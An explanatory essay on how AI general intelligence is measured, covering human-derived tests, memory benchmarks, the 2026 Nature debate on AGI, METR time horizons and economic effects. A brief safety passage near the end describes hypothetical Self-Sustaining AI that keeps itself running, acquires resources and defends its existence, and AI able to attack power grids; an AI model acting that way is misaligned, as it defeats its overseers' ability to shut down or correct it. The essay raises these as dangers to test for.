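Tests written for people also leave out redundant questions. Decoding a shift cipher means moving every letter back by a fixed number of places. Someone who can do this for a shift of 13 can do it for a shift of 12, so a human test needn't include both, but they may be very different tasks for a language model.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, predicted such differences from how language models are trained. They took the idea from biology. Clark's nutcrackers, which hide thousands of seeds each year and must find them months later, do better on spatial memory tests than scrub jays, which depend much less on hidden seeds. Likewise, models are trained mostly to predict the next word of internet text, so they should do better on tasks and answers that are common in that text.

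The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven simple tasks. These are some of GPT-4's results:

| Task | Common case | Rare case |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift cipher, when the answer is a probable or an improbable series of words | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words, with the same difference in the answers | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into the usual version of Pig Latin, a word game, or into a rare one | 42% | 23% |

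GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when each letter was shifted by 13, a cipher people often use online to hide spoilers. When the shift was 12, it decoded the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet," which is fluent English but wrong.

McCoy and colleagues explain such errors with a rule of probability:

P(answer | code) ∝ P(code | answer) × P(answer)

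The last term is how common the answer is in ordinary text. If the model could decode perfectly, this term wouldn't matter, because only one answer would fit the code. But suppose the model is unsure of the letters, and the code seems to fit the right sentence five times as well as a wrong one. If the wrong sentence is 20 times as common, it is four times as probable overall. The researchers claim only that models' errors should look as if they came from this calculation, not that models do it.

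They also don't claim that models can't learn rare ciphers, only that rare cases are harder. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), a follow-up study, tested OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. The model did much better than earlier ones on many of the tasks, but it still did better on common cases than on rare ones. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a method of writing better prompts, which improved results most for the less common shifts. These studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and the gap may be much smaller in the strongest models today.

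The method could stay useful after these results no longer hold, because it gives testers a way to look for weaknesses that no list of human abilities would suggest. Reasoning models now also train by solving problems and getting feedback on the answers, so a complete prediction of their weaknesses would have to account for what that training rewards as well.

### Tests made for AI systems

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, think that an intelligence or personality score for a language model may be meaningless. Similarly, a heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm might display a number even though the robot has no pulse. They want researchers to stop using human tests on AI systems and to develop tests for AI instead. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, also question whether models should take tests written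 for people.

Sühr and colleagues point out that psychologists develop a test for a particular population. The psychologists start with a theory of some human trait, write questions that should reflect it, try them on a sample of people, and keep the ones that work. When a language model takes the test, the questions may not reflect the trait in models, or models may not have the trait at all.

A model can appear to have a typical human personality on a personality test even if it gives the same answer to every question. Such a test might ask people to rate "I am talkative" and "I am usually quiet" from 1 to 5, and then reverse the second rating so that a high score always means outgoing. A model that answers 4 to everything gets 4 for the first statement and 2 for the second, an average of 3. In one large sample, people's averages on the main personality traits were between 2.89 and 3.66,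 so the model's score looks typical.

To detect such problems, Sühr and colleagues would check for measurement invariance, the condition that a score reflects the same ability or trait in the same way in both groups. They write each answer as

answer = intercept + loading × trait + noise

A question's loading is how strongly the answer depends on the trait being measured, and its intercept is how high test-takers tend to score regardless of their level of the trait. Researchers estimate both separately for people and for models. If a question has a loading of 0.7 in people and 0.1 in models, models' answers to it are very weak evidence about the trait. If the loadings match but the intercepts don't, some questions are easier for one group for reasons unrelated to the trait, so comparing the groups' average scores would be misleading.

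Researchers need this check before they can treat a person's score and a model's score as amounts of the same trait. But it requires answers from many models, which, unlike most people in a study, are not independent of one another. A failed check shows only that this test can't be used to compare models with people, not that models lack the ability.

Sühr and colleagues admit that researchers must solve four open problems before they can develop AI tests in a principled way. One difficulty is deciding what to measure. It is hard to begin without some idea of reasoning or memory, and we get those ideas from people. Millière and Rathkopf suggest starting with human abilities and revising the categories as researchers learn how models work. Chollet similarly would use what psychologists know about designing tests, but not their existing tests, because developers can study those and program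 the answers.

Testing people individually may not capture everything that makes them capable. Mitchell told the writer Benjamin Riley, in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human* (2026), that she thinks human generality comes more from our social surroundings than from our individual minds. If she is right, testing one person and one model in isolation leaves out much of what we want to compare.

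### Does human-like behaviour show human-like thinking?

In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues presented Centaur, a language model trained on more than ten million human decisions from 160 psychological experiments. It predicts people's choices well across many kinds of experiment, and its developers consider it a candidate for a unified theory of how people think.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, argue that Centaur's success at predicting human choices does not show that it thinks as people do. Developers trained it to make these predictions, so its success is no surprise. The paper calls it an "ascription fallacy" to infer from similar behaviour that a machine thinks like a person. Aeroplanes and birds both fly, but studying a jet engine would not explain how a bird uses its wings.

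An experiment with the two-step task supports this argument. Psychologists use the task, in which a person's first choice affects which options come next, to study how people learn from rewards. Some language models without Centaur's special training matched human choices about as well as Centaur did when they received a description of the task. Models without that training also matched patterns in human brain scans about as well. These results show that Centaur's behaviour is weak evidence that it works in the same way as people, though they don't prove that it works differently.

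LAPITHS, the framework that Da Pelo and colleagues propose, also considers how closely a system's structure resembles the human mind and how many kinds of task it can do. Structural resemblance makes sense as a criterion for a theory of human thinking, but it would be a strange requirement for a general test of intelligence because it would count against a machine that solved every problem in its own way.

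Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind avoid this question because their framework is about what a system accomplishes, not how. That is a good answer to Da Pelo and colleagues if the aim is to learn what an AI system can do.

Judging a system only by its results does not fully answer the ConceptARC study, because a tester can check only a limited number of tasks, and a shortcut may work on all of them and fail on the next. Burnell and colleagues recognise this risk, which is one reason they want private and varied tasks. They add that good results on such tasks do not replace testing a system in the job it will do. Enough variety should expose many shortcuts, but how a system works is still useful evidence about what it will do next, even if it is not part of the definition of the ability.

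Much of the disagreement comes from treating three different claims as one:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The system can do these tasks | Correct answers to new questions under fair conditions |
| It has the general ability | Success in many formats, including cases where likely shortcuts fail |
| It thinks as people do | Similar answers and errors, and evidence about its internal processes |

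The AGI score and the DeepMind framework need the second claim but not the third.

### Making a human test usable

Most of the problems above have a practical check:

- **Match the conditions.** People and models should get equivalent instructions, examples, time and tools. Testers should report any differences that remain.
- **Test the other demands separately.** If a reasoning puzzle uses images, testers should also ask the system to copy the image. If it can't, its failure on the puzzle says little about its reasoning.
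- **Change what shouldn't matter.** Testers can replace symbols, reword questions or use rare versions of a task. They should give people the same changes, because some of them may make the task harder for everyone.
- **Use several new cases for each rule.** Ten grids reveal more than one, especially if some of them would defeat a likely shortcut.
- **Ask how the system got its answer.** Its explanation may be wrong, but testers can check whether it matches the answer and then whether the stated method works on other cases.
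- **Compare individual questions across many people and models.** This is the check for measurement invariance, and it matters most when someone wants to compare their average scores.
- **Check what the score predicts.** A memory test is useful for a model if models that do well on it also remember more in real work.

Few tests need all of these. A company that wants to know whether a model can correct invoices can give it a varied set of new invoices, but a claim that the model has better working memory than most people needs much more evidence.

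The digit test at the start of this section would fail the first check, because the model can still read the list when it answers and the person can't. Testers could make the conditions more similar by removing the list from the model's input before asking for the digits. A model with no other way to store them would then score zero. The revised test would be a fairer measure of whether a model can remember something that is no longer in its input, but a poor guide to how it handles documents that remain there.

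## Is a missing human ability a real gap?

Suppose a user tells an AI assistant on Monday to put the due date at the top of every invoice. The software around the language model saves this instruction as a note. A week later, the software adds the note to the model's input, and the model puts the date in the right place. The model itself has not changed, and without the note it would have no information about the request. Does the assistant have a long-term memory, or does the note make up for the lack of one?

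### Two verdicts on one assistant

Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a zero for long-term memory storage, and they would probably give this assistant a zero too. They test storage in a separate session from the one in which the system received the information, with external tools disabled. Most tests come after 48 hours' worth of other experiences, and tests of user preferences come after a week's worth. The system might have to retell the plot of a 3,000-word story, use a cipher it has learned by name, or say which of several invented people is a botanist. They give internet search as an example of an external tool and don't mention a system's own notes. But they regard retrieving stored documents as a capability contortion, so a strict grader would switch the notes off.

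They also count it as a contortion when developers keep everything in the context window, the text that a model can take in at once. In their view, such workarounds can mislead people about how close AGI is. For example, searching documents hides the fact that the model can't reliably recall what it learned in training and has no store of private experiences that it keeps up to date.

Under the DeepMind framework, the assistant would keep its notes during the test. Burnell and colleagues argue that testing the bare model is becoming impractical, because companies often don't disclose how their systems work and the parts may be hard to separate. Testing the bare model would also reveal little about the product people use. Burnell and colleagues judge memory by how much a system can remember, for how long and how accurately, and the assistant did well by that measure.

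They don't accept every aid. If a system answers a history question by searching the internet, the test measures search rather than memory. They also want the people in the comparison to have the same tools as the system, which matters a great deal for memory. One of Hendrycks and colleagues' sample questions is "Can you remind me what our grocery list is?", and a system has to recall at least 90% of a list of 10 to 20 words after the delay. Many adults would fail this, which is why people write grocery lists. An assistant with notes will beat nearly all people who have to rely on memory, but it will do no better than people who can use paper.

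So two frameworks based on human cognition can give the same assistant a zero and an excellent result. They differ on where the system ends, and comparing it with people doesn't settle that. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a real long-term memory could be an added module, such as a small set of extra weights (the numbers inside a model that determine its answers) that training keeps adjusting. The boundary therefore isn't simply between the model and everything outside it. A file of notes is also an added part that changes with experience. To count the module but not the file, Hendrycks and colleagues need to show that the module would do something the file can't.

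### Notebooks and calculators

People rely on external aids too. In their 1998 paper *The Extended Mind*, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art. Inga remembers the address. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so it is part of his mind. They say that if we would call a process thinking when it happens inside the head, we should also call it thinking when it happens outside.

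"The Extended Mind" doesn't treat every library and telephone book as part of the mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because he always has it with him, finds what he needs easily and trusts it without checking. He also wrote the entries himself, because he believed them. The invoice assistant's notes meet similar conditions if the software always supplies them. Internet search has a weaker claim, since the system has never seen most of what it finds. The argument therefore supports counting the notes as memory, but not counting every tool.

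A person with a calculator can do the accounts, and for most purposes that is what matters, though Burnell and colleagues mention the opposite intuition, that picking up a calculator doesn't make a person more intelligent. A calculator replaces mental arithmetic almost perfectly. A notebook is a poorer replacement for memory, because people remember more than they can write down. A baker who lost all memory overnight could read yesterday's recipe in the morning, but would have to relearn how the dough should feel.

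Even if notes are part of the system, they may not be enough. Hendrycks and colleagues object on practical grounds that long contexts take a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and stop working when a task requires days or weeks of accumulated experience. Suppose a job produces 10,000 words of records a day and the model reads all the records so far once a day. On day 20 it reads 200,000 words. Over the 20 days it reads 2.1 million, although only 200,000 of them were new. Developers can reduce the computation by storing some of the model's calculations or by summarising old records, but a summary leaves things out.

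### Does the workaround hold over long tasks?

High scores on memory tests don't settle whether a missing human ability is a real gap. *MemoryArena* (2026) points out that memory systems now score close to the maximum on many existing tests, but that it remains unclear whether this helps an AI agent do its work. For example, an agent may be able to repeat a customer's complaint word for word and still make the mistake behind it with the next customer.

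*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents improve with experience. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing labels. For example, some prices are in cents and others in dollars, and nobody tells the agent which. The agent gets up to 15 database lookups per question and scores higher for using fewer. Halfway through, the owners reorganise the database, so some of what the agent has learned becomes false.

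A high score could come from general skill and not from learning. The researchers therefore ran each system twice, once with its memory of earlier questions and once with a fresh start on every question. They defined the gain as

(score with memory − score without) / (best possible score − score without)

If a system scores 0.2 without memory and 0.4 with it, and the best possible score is 1, the gain is 0.2/0.8, or 25%. These are some of the average results over six kinds of task, which also included forecasting sales and playing poker:

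| Model | What it kept | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The full history | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notes it wrote itself | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | The full history | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Memories selected by a program, Mem0 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notes it wrote itself | 7.8% | $14.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | A playbook of lessons, ACE | 8.6% | $62.80 |

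The 25.4% gain was the highest of any system. Memory clearly helped, but it produced only about a quarter of the possible improvement. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems, although Mem0 did equally well with GPT-5.4 in the table. Their conclusion is a problem for the view that the workaround is good enough, because Hendrycks and colleagues expect keeping the full history to fail over long periods. The longest of these tasks had 90 parts, and the others had a few dozen at most. An assistant that works for a year will produce far more history than that.

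Models often held on to an early mistake even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong, and some kept using old information after the environment had changed. Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook as part of his mind partly because he trusts it without checking, but in these tasks, trusting old notes too much was a weakness.

But the study can't show that human memory would have done better, because the ranking includes no people. People also cling to old beliefs. The researchers didn't test any method that changes a model's weights either, so the low gains don't show that such a method is the solution.

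#### Work that builds on earlier work

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) comes closer to a real job. Each of its 120 tasks consists of five assignments for the same role. More than 50 professionals helped to write the tasks. In one, the agent works for a team that uses an old processor design. It lists the faults that later versions have fixed, then diagnoses one of them, adapts the fixes, checks the design's security, and writes a notice for customers. Later assignments depend on earlier results, and the agent has to pass each one to reach the next. The models' weights stay fixed, but the agents can keep notes and reusable procedures.

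The best system, Claude Opus 5 with the Claude Code harness, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks. It had a second attempt at each assignment, with some feedback after a failure. The results sound like strong evidence of poor memory, but the arithmetic allows a different explanation. Imagine a system that has a 75% chance of passing any assignment it reaches, and neither improves nor gets worse with experience. It would complete all five 0.75⁵ = 24% of the time. On average it would pass

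0.75 + 0.75² + 0.75³ + 0.75⁴ + 0.75⁵ = 2.29

assignments out of five, or 46%. These figures are almost the same as the real ones. The assignments are also hard in themselves, since each has about 27 requirements on average and a single miss means failure. The headline results therefore show that agents are unreliable over long projects, but not that forgetting is the reason. Running the same agents with their notes erased after each assignment, much as Asawa and colleagues gave their systems a fresh start on every question, would help to separate the two.

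#### Changing the notes or changing the model

There are good reasons to expect notes to cause problems. According to *ActiveMem* (2026), complete records fill up the context and make it harder to find what matters, while summaries lose the details of how to carry out a procedure. However, *Learning on the Job* (2026) concludes that agents with fixed weights can learn from the feedback they get during ordinary work.

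*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) suggests that both can be right. It compares ways to keep a model up to date, some of which change its weights and others only its input. Compressing the context saved resources but did little to help models learn new tasks. Training the model with rewards during use worked best when facts had changed, though errors in the rewards could mislead it. The paper concludes that some changes require new weights while others need only outside support. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) also supports using both, because training can make an agent better at using its stored experience.

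On this evidence, the memory gap was real for the systems researchers tested in 2026, in the sense that they missed much that they could have learned from their work. It is much less clear that the solution has to resemble human memory. A good filing system, frequent small changes to the weights, or a mixture of the two might close the gap.

### The exchange in *Nature*

The same question arises for intelligence as a whole. In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that current language models are already generally intelligent. They start from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They think people refuse to apply this definition to machines partly because of anthropocentric bias.

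Their evidence comes in three levels, as Erika Johnson of UC San Diego explains in the university's account of the essay:

- **Turing test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a separate study at the same university in 2025, judges took the model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.
- **Expert level:** gold-medal results in academic olympiads, doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
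- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Chen and his co-authors say that the best models have reached the expert level, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. They don't require a machine to make a revolutionary discovery, because hardly any people have made one.

They then go through human traits that a general intelligence can do without. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes several of their arguments:

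- **A body.** Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and this did not make him less intelligent.
- **Goals of its own.** The Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a source of accurate answers, would be intelligent even if it spoke only when someone asked a question.
- **Fast learning.** A chess master who needed ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who needed a single year.
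- **Freedom from error.** Models make things up, but people have false memories and often state them with confidence.

The argument about Hawking works against a requirement to move. But as Daniel Story points out in the comments on Daily Nous, the authors define general intelligence by what humans can do, and yet call it anthropocentric to include tasks that involve the body. They could answer that moving isn't a cognitive task, but controlling a body takes a lot of cognition. The chess example conflicts directly with Chollet's view. He would agree that the two masters play equally well, but add that playing strength is skill, not intelligence.

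Another commenter, Tim Maudlin, raises an old objection to judging intelligence by behaviour alone. A large enough table of stored answers could pass any typed test, but nobody would call the table intelligent, so right answers don't guarantee intelligence. This objection is weaker against language models, because they can answer many questions that nobody has asked before and because no such table could be built in practice.

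A third commenter, David Duffy, compares language models' memory to that of people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a brain disorder that can leave someone unable to recall recent conversations. He doesn't think such deficits rule out general intelligence. That seems right, but "Is this a real gap?" can also mean "Does the missing ability matter in practice?" Someone with severe amnesia may reason well and speak several languages but still need a lot of help to hold down a job, so the missing ability matters very much even though it doesn't disqualify them from being intelligent.

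#### The reply

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus published a short reply in *Nature* and a longer version in Marcus's newsletter, in the post *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They say that Chen and his co-authors mistake high test scores for intelligence. They argue that AGI has historically meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, whereas benchmarks measure narrow skills under controlled conditions. Companies also train models on material that closely resembles the tests. Much simpler chatbots have reportedly passed versions of the Turing test by fooling inexperienced judges.

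They add that the same behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including ones they had never seen. This doesn't mean that pigeons can reason about people. In a more recent study, language models and people rated the reliability of news sources and often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers.

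The news study is good evidence of a weakness, but it doesn't show that behaviour is a poor guide to intelligence. Confidence in the wrong cases is behaviour too, and the researchers found it by choosing harder cases. Giving the pigeons other tasks would also reveal their limits.

Marcus and his co-authors' economic evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, and reports that few firms earn much from it. But firms can be slow to adopt a useful technology for reasons such as cost, regulation and habit. Hendrycks and colleagues, who include Marcus, say that their AGI score doesn't directly predict automation. It is hard to define general intelligence separately from automation and then use slow automation as evidence against it.

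#### What is a matter of fact

Several of the disagreements would remain even if both sides agreed on every test result:

| Question | Kind of disagreement |
|---|---|
| Do current models cope with tasks unlike those in their training? | Fact |
| Do they recognise when their evidence is too weak? | Fact |
| Do they keep improving over weeks in the same job? | Fact |
| Does a general intelligence have to learn as quickly as a person? | Definition |
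| How reliable must it be? | Definition |
| Does it have to work in a humanlike way? | Definition |

The last row is partly about facts too, because knowing how a system works helps predict where it will fail. But if two systems would succeed and fail at exactly the same tasks, calling only one of them intelligent would depend entirely on how intelligence is defined.

### A test both sides could accept

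Chen et al. want to judge machines as we judge people, by what they do. Marcus et al. want to see flexibility in new situations. Both groups should be able to accept a long task as a test if it is new to everyone who takes it.

Imagine that an AI system and a group of new employees spend eight weeks handling complaints for an invented company. The testers write all the material themselves and keep it private, so no model can have trained on it. Both the people and the system can take notes. Hendrycks and colleagues would object to the notes in a test of memory alone, but here the aim is to find out whether notes can replace memory. The two views predict different results for some parts of the job:

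| Part of the job | If notes are an adequate substitute | If notes hide a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' names and orders | The system keeps up with people | The system keeps up with people |
| A refund policy that changes in week four | It soon stops applying the old policy | The old policy keeps coming back |
| Telling serious complaints from minor ones, learned from hundreds of cases | It improves about as much as people do | It stops improving while people continue |
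| A growing pile of records | Speed and cost stay much the same | The work gets slower and more expensive |

The first row can't show which view is right, but it does show whether the notes work at all. To measure learning rather than general skill, the testers should calculate the gain, as Asawa and colleagues did, by comparing the system with a copy that loses its notes every evening. There is no equivalent for people, but recruits who start in week eight could serve as the comparison.

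The testers should also include a version of the system that updates its weights each night. If it keeps improving past the point where the system with notes stops, the missing ability was a real gap, and updating the weights helps fill it. If both stop at the same point, the weakness is in how the model learns from experience, and moving the memory inside the model won't help.

If the system with notes did as well as the employees in every row, the zero for memory storage would still describe how the system works, but it would no longer be evidence that the system lacks anything it needs for a job like this. If the system fell further behind each week, Chen and his co-authors could still call it generally intelligent, because they don't require fast learning. But they would have to accept that a general intelligence can spend two months in an ordinary job without learning to do it properly.

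## What the choice of standard changes in practice

A developer who wants to raise GPT-5's AGI score would probably start with long-term memory storage, where the model got no points. A developer who agrees with Chollet would instead look for ways to make the model learn from fewer examples. The choice of standard also affects which dangers testers look for and when forecasters expect AGI. For several years, it also affected OpenAI and Microsoft's obligations to each other.

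### Working on the lowest scores

Hendrycks and colleagues match many of the missing points to research already under way. Meta is building "world models", which should help a system notice when a video shows something physically impossible. World Labs, founded by the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, works on the kind of spatial memory people use to find their way around. Weak visual reasoning also limits AI agents that have to use complex software for office work.

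One suggestion for long-term memory is a module such as a LoRA adapter. A language model stores most of its weights in large tables of numbers. Suppose one table has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves this table unchanged and adds to it the product of two thin tables, for example 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096. Training adjusts only the 65,536 numbers in the thin tables, about 0.4% as many, so a system could update them often as it gains experience.

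A module like this would make safety testing harder. Companies test a model before they release it, but if its weights change every night, the model in use months later is not the one they tested. Notes can change a system's behaviour too, but a person can read a file of notes and delete a bad line, which nobody can do with 65,536 numbers. So even if the zero for memory storage is a real gap, developers have a reason to fill it with notes wherever notes work well enough.

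### DeepMind's competition for new tests

Developers can't work on a weakness that nobody has measured. Burnell and colleagues opened a competition on Kaggle, a website for data science contests, to get the tests their framework was missing. It covered learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The prizes totaled $200,000, with $10,000 for each of the two best entries on each faculty and four grand prizes of $25,000.

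One of the winning entries on executive functions was Turn Bench, a set of simple games. In some of them, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them, and the target changes halfway through. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by Turn Bench co-author zxsimon, describes how Claude Haiku spent five days on a farm that it could no longer finish in time. It called this "a critical mistake", wrote "I must finish what I started", and kept building. In another game, Qwen3-30B found the best creature for a battle on its third turn, then spent about ten turns confirming that the others were worse, by which time the rules had changed.

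These are recognisable failures of planning and flexibility, but they don't yet show how the models compare with people. Five people tried the battle games and found them trivial, but five people are far from the representative sample the framework calls for. zxsimon also doubts that good results on Turn Bench would carry over to real work. Decades of research link people's test scores to job success, but there is little such research on language models.

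GAUGE, which won a grand prize, tests whether a model's behavior matches the uncertainty it expresses. A model may correctly say it is unsure and then answer anyway, according to *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026), a press release from the winners' employer, Eros Innovation. The researchers tried GAUGE on eight models, with questions on mathematics, logic and facts.

Bets are one way to test whether a model acts on its stated confidence. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three, and declining to answer earns nothing. If the model's probability of being right is p, its expected score for answering is p − 3(1 − p), so it should answer only if p is above 75%. If it reports 60% confidence and still answers, either the report doesn't match its internal estimate or it doesn't use that estimate to decide whether to answer.

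The human standard has been useful in the case of metacognition. Metacognition is on the list because people have it, but anyone who relies on an AI system for medical or legal advice needs to know whether the system stops when it is unsure, however unlike a person it is in other ways.

#### Simple questions, every time

In November 2026 DeepMind and Kaggle launched another test, Humanity's First Exam. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes 544 elementary questions with text and images, covering 20 basic capabilities. One asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. A model has to answer such questions and slight variations of them correctly every time, which is much harder than answering them correctly once. If a model has a 95% chance of answering each of ten variations correctly and its errors are independent, it will get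 all ten right only 60% of the time.

*Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the launch came with $50,000 in prizes for people who find more tasks that the best models still fail. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but a collection of questions that models get wrong can't show what share of everyday questions they get right, and the score will be lower than ordinary use would suggest.

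Tests based on people also become less useful as systems improve. Once a system beats everyone in the sample, its percentile can't rise. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) names two open problems for testing systems beyond this point. One is to design tests of general ability that need little or no human input and still distinguish between systems above the human level. The other is to measure how the abilities of groups of agents grow with computing power.

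### The Turing Trap

Should developers want to fill in the human profile at all? The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who later co-wrote the AGI definition, warned against making human imitation the main goal of AI in *The Turing Trap* (2022). His argument has several steps:

1. A machine that does what a worker does can replace the worker. A machine that does what no person can do usually makes people's work more valuable.
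2. Workers whom machines can replace lose bargaining power, and with it political influence. The owners of the machines gain both.
3. People without economic or political power can't easily change the arrangement, which is why he calls it a trap.
4. Researchers, employers and governments all have reasons to favour replacement too much. Matching people is an attractive goal for researchers, employers can automate a task without redesigning the business, and the United States taxes labour more heavily than capital.

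He adds that imitation limits what machines can achieve. If someone had automated all the work of ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had plenty of cheap pots and tunics, but no modern medicine.

The AGI score fits his description in one way, since it mostly gives points only for things that educated people do (generating video is one exception). A company that wanted a higher score would have no reason to give its system a sense that people lack. But a better memory would make an AI system a better helper as well as a better replacement. Hendrycks and colleagues also distinguish AGI from what they call Replacement AI, which does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. The warning applies more directly to OpenAI's charter, which makes replacing workers the goal by defining AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically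 valuable work".

Some evidence supports the first step. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied American payroll records. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by 13% relative to other workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. It fell mainly in occupations where people used AI to automate tasks, with no similar fall where they used it to assist their own work. In an August 2026 update, they put the gap for young workers at 19% but reported no widespread displacement. These are comparisons between occupations, not experiments, so other changes in hiring may explain part of the gap.

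Even if AI caused all of it, this would not show that imitating human cognition was to blame. The models had very uneven abilities and almost no long-term memory, so they could replace some junior staff without being much like them. Imitation can also help workers. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed more than 5,000 customer support agents. An AI assistant trained on earlier human conversations suggested replies. Agents using it solved 15% more problems per hour, and most of the benefit went to less experienced ones. The assistant passed on the best workers' habits to the rest. Whether a system replaces people therefore depends on how employers use it as well as on how closely it resembles people.

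### Dangerous abilities can come first

Waiting for AI to match a human cognitive profile can be a mistake for safety. Hendrycks and colleagues list dangerous kinds of AI that could arrive before AGI, including Cyberwarfare AI, which can plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on power grids, financial systems and other critical infrastructure, and Self-Sustaining AI, which can keep itself running indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence. None of the ten domains in the AGI score directly measures either, so a system that is unable to process audio and scores zero for memory storage could still be able to break into a power company's computers.

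*Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, identified GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety rules, a model reached this level if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI restricted access to Astra's strongest cyber abilities, and it did not have to decide first whether Astra was AGI. A rule that applied only to AGI could not have taken effect until that question was settled.

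Burnell and colleagues say that policymakers find it hard to write effective rules without a sound way to measure progress toward AGI. Their point is fair for long-term planning, such as preparing schools and labour markets for systems with broad abilities, but for a specific danger it is usually better to measure the danger itself.

A profile can still help explain what a dangerous system could do. A hacking system that forgets everything after an hour would need a person's help to run a campaign lasting months. But this conclusion is only safe if testers have tried the workarounds, because an attacker will give the system a database to make up for its poor memory. Disconnecting such aids makes sense in a test of whether a model has its own memory, but in a safety test it could hide the danger. DeepMind's approach of testing the whole system is better for safety tests, and testers should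 add any other tools an attacker could easily obtain.

#### Measuring tasks in human time

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses people differently. It estimates how long skilled people need for each task in a set, mostly software tasks, then tests an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. The model's time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success.

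A simple version of the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + t/h)

where t is the time that people need and h is the model's time horizon. If h is one hour, the model succeeds at 50% of one-hour tasks, 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. METR's figures from January 2026, in *Time Horizon 1.1*, gave GPT-4 a horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 one of 214 minutes.

This measure needs no theory of how the mind divides into abilities. It doesn't matter whether the model plans, remembers or reasons as people do, or at all. The result is also easy to apply, because a manager or a safety tester has some idea of what a four-hour programming task involves.

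Measuring an AI's horizon by how long tasks take people assumes that tasks which take people longer are generally harder for AI. This holds for much of programming, but not for every kind of task. Adding up a thousand numbers takes a person a long time and a computer almost none, while a person can see in a second that someone has stuck a picture of a banana on a door, which an AI may find hard. A strange intelligence could have a horizon of days for one kind of work and seconds for another, so its horizon for software is weak evidence of its ability in nursing.

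METR also says that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), it could only put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. A model's horizon is the task length at which it fails half the time, and a strong model may not fail that often on any task in the set. Suppose the longest tasks take people 16 hours, there are 20 of them, and the estimate depends on these alone. If the model completes 16, the simple curve gives a horizon of 64 hours, but two more successes by luck would raise it to 144 hours.

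Longer tasks would solve this, but they are expensive because skilled people have to be paid to spend days on each one. Any standard that needs a human baseline has this practical weakness, and the baseline gets more expensive as the systems become more interesting.

### The claims of September 2026

After OpenAI released Astra, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". Greg Brockman of OpenAI said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), published by the AGI Society, a research association, points out that neither man gave a definition of AGI, a test for it or the level of evidence needed to establish it. The society therefore compared Astra with tests that researchers had already proposed.

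Astra's results were mixed. It did extremely well on ARC-AGI-3 with one of two harnesses, and OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. It did less well on practical work, scoring 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Some older proposals had no results for Astra. For Turing's imitation game, for example, AGI Society could cite evidence only from earlier GPT models.

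Gary Marcus answered Huang with a list of ten very different tasks he had drawn up with Miles Brundage. They had said that completing at least eight would be strong evidence that a system had general intelligence. Setting a pass mark in advance is better than choosing one after seeing the results, whatever one thinks of the tasks.

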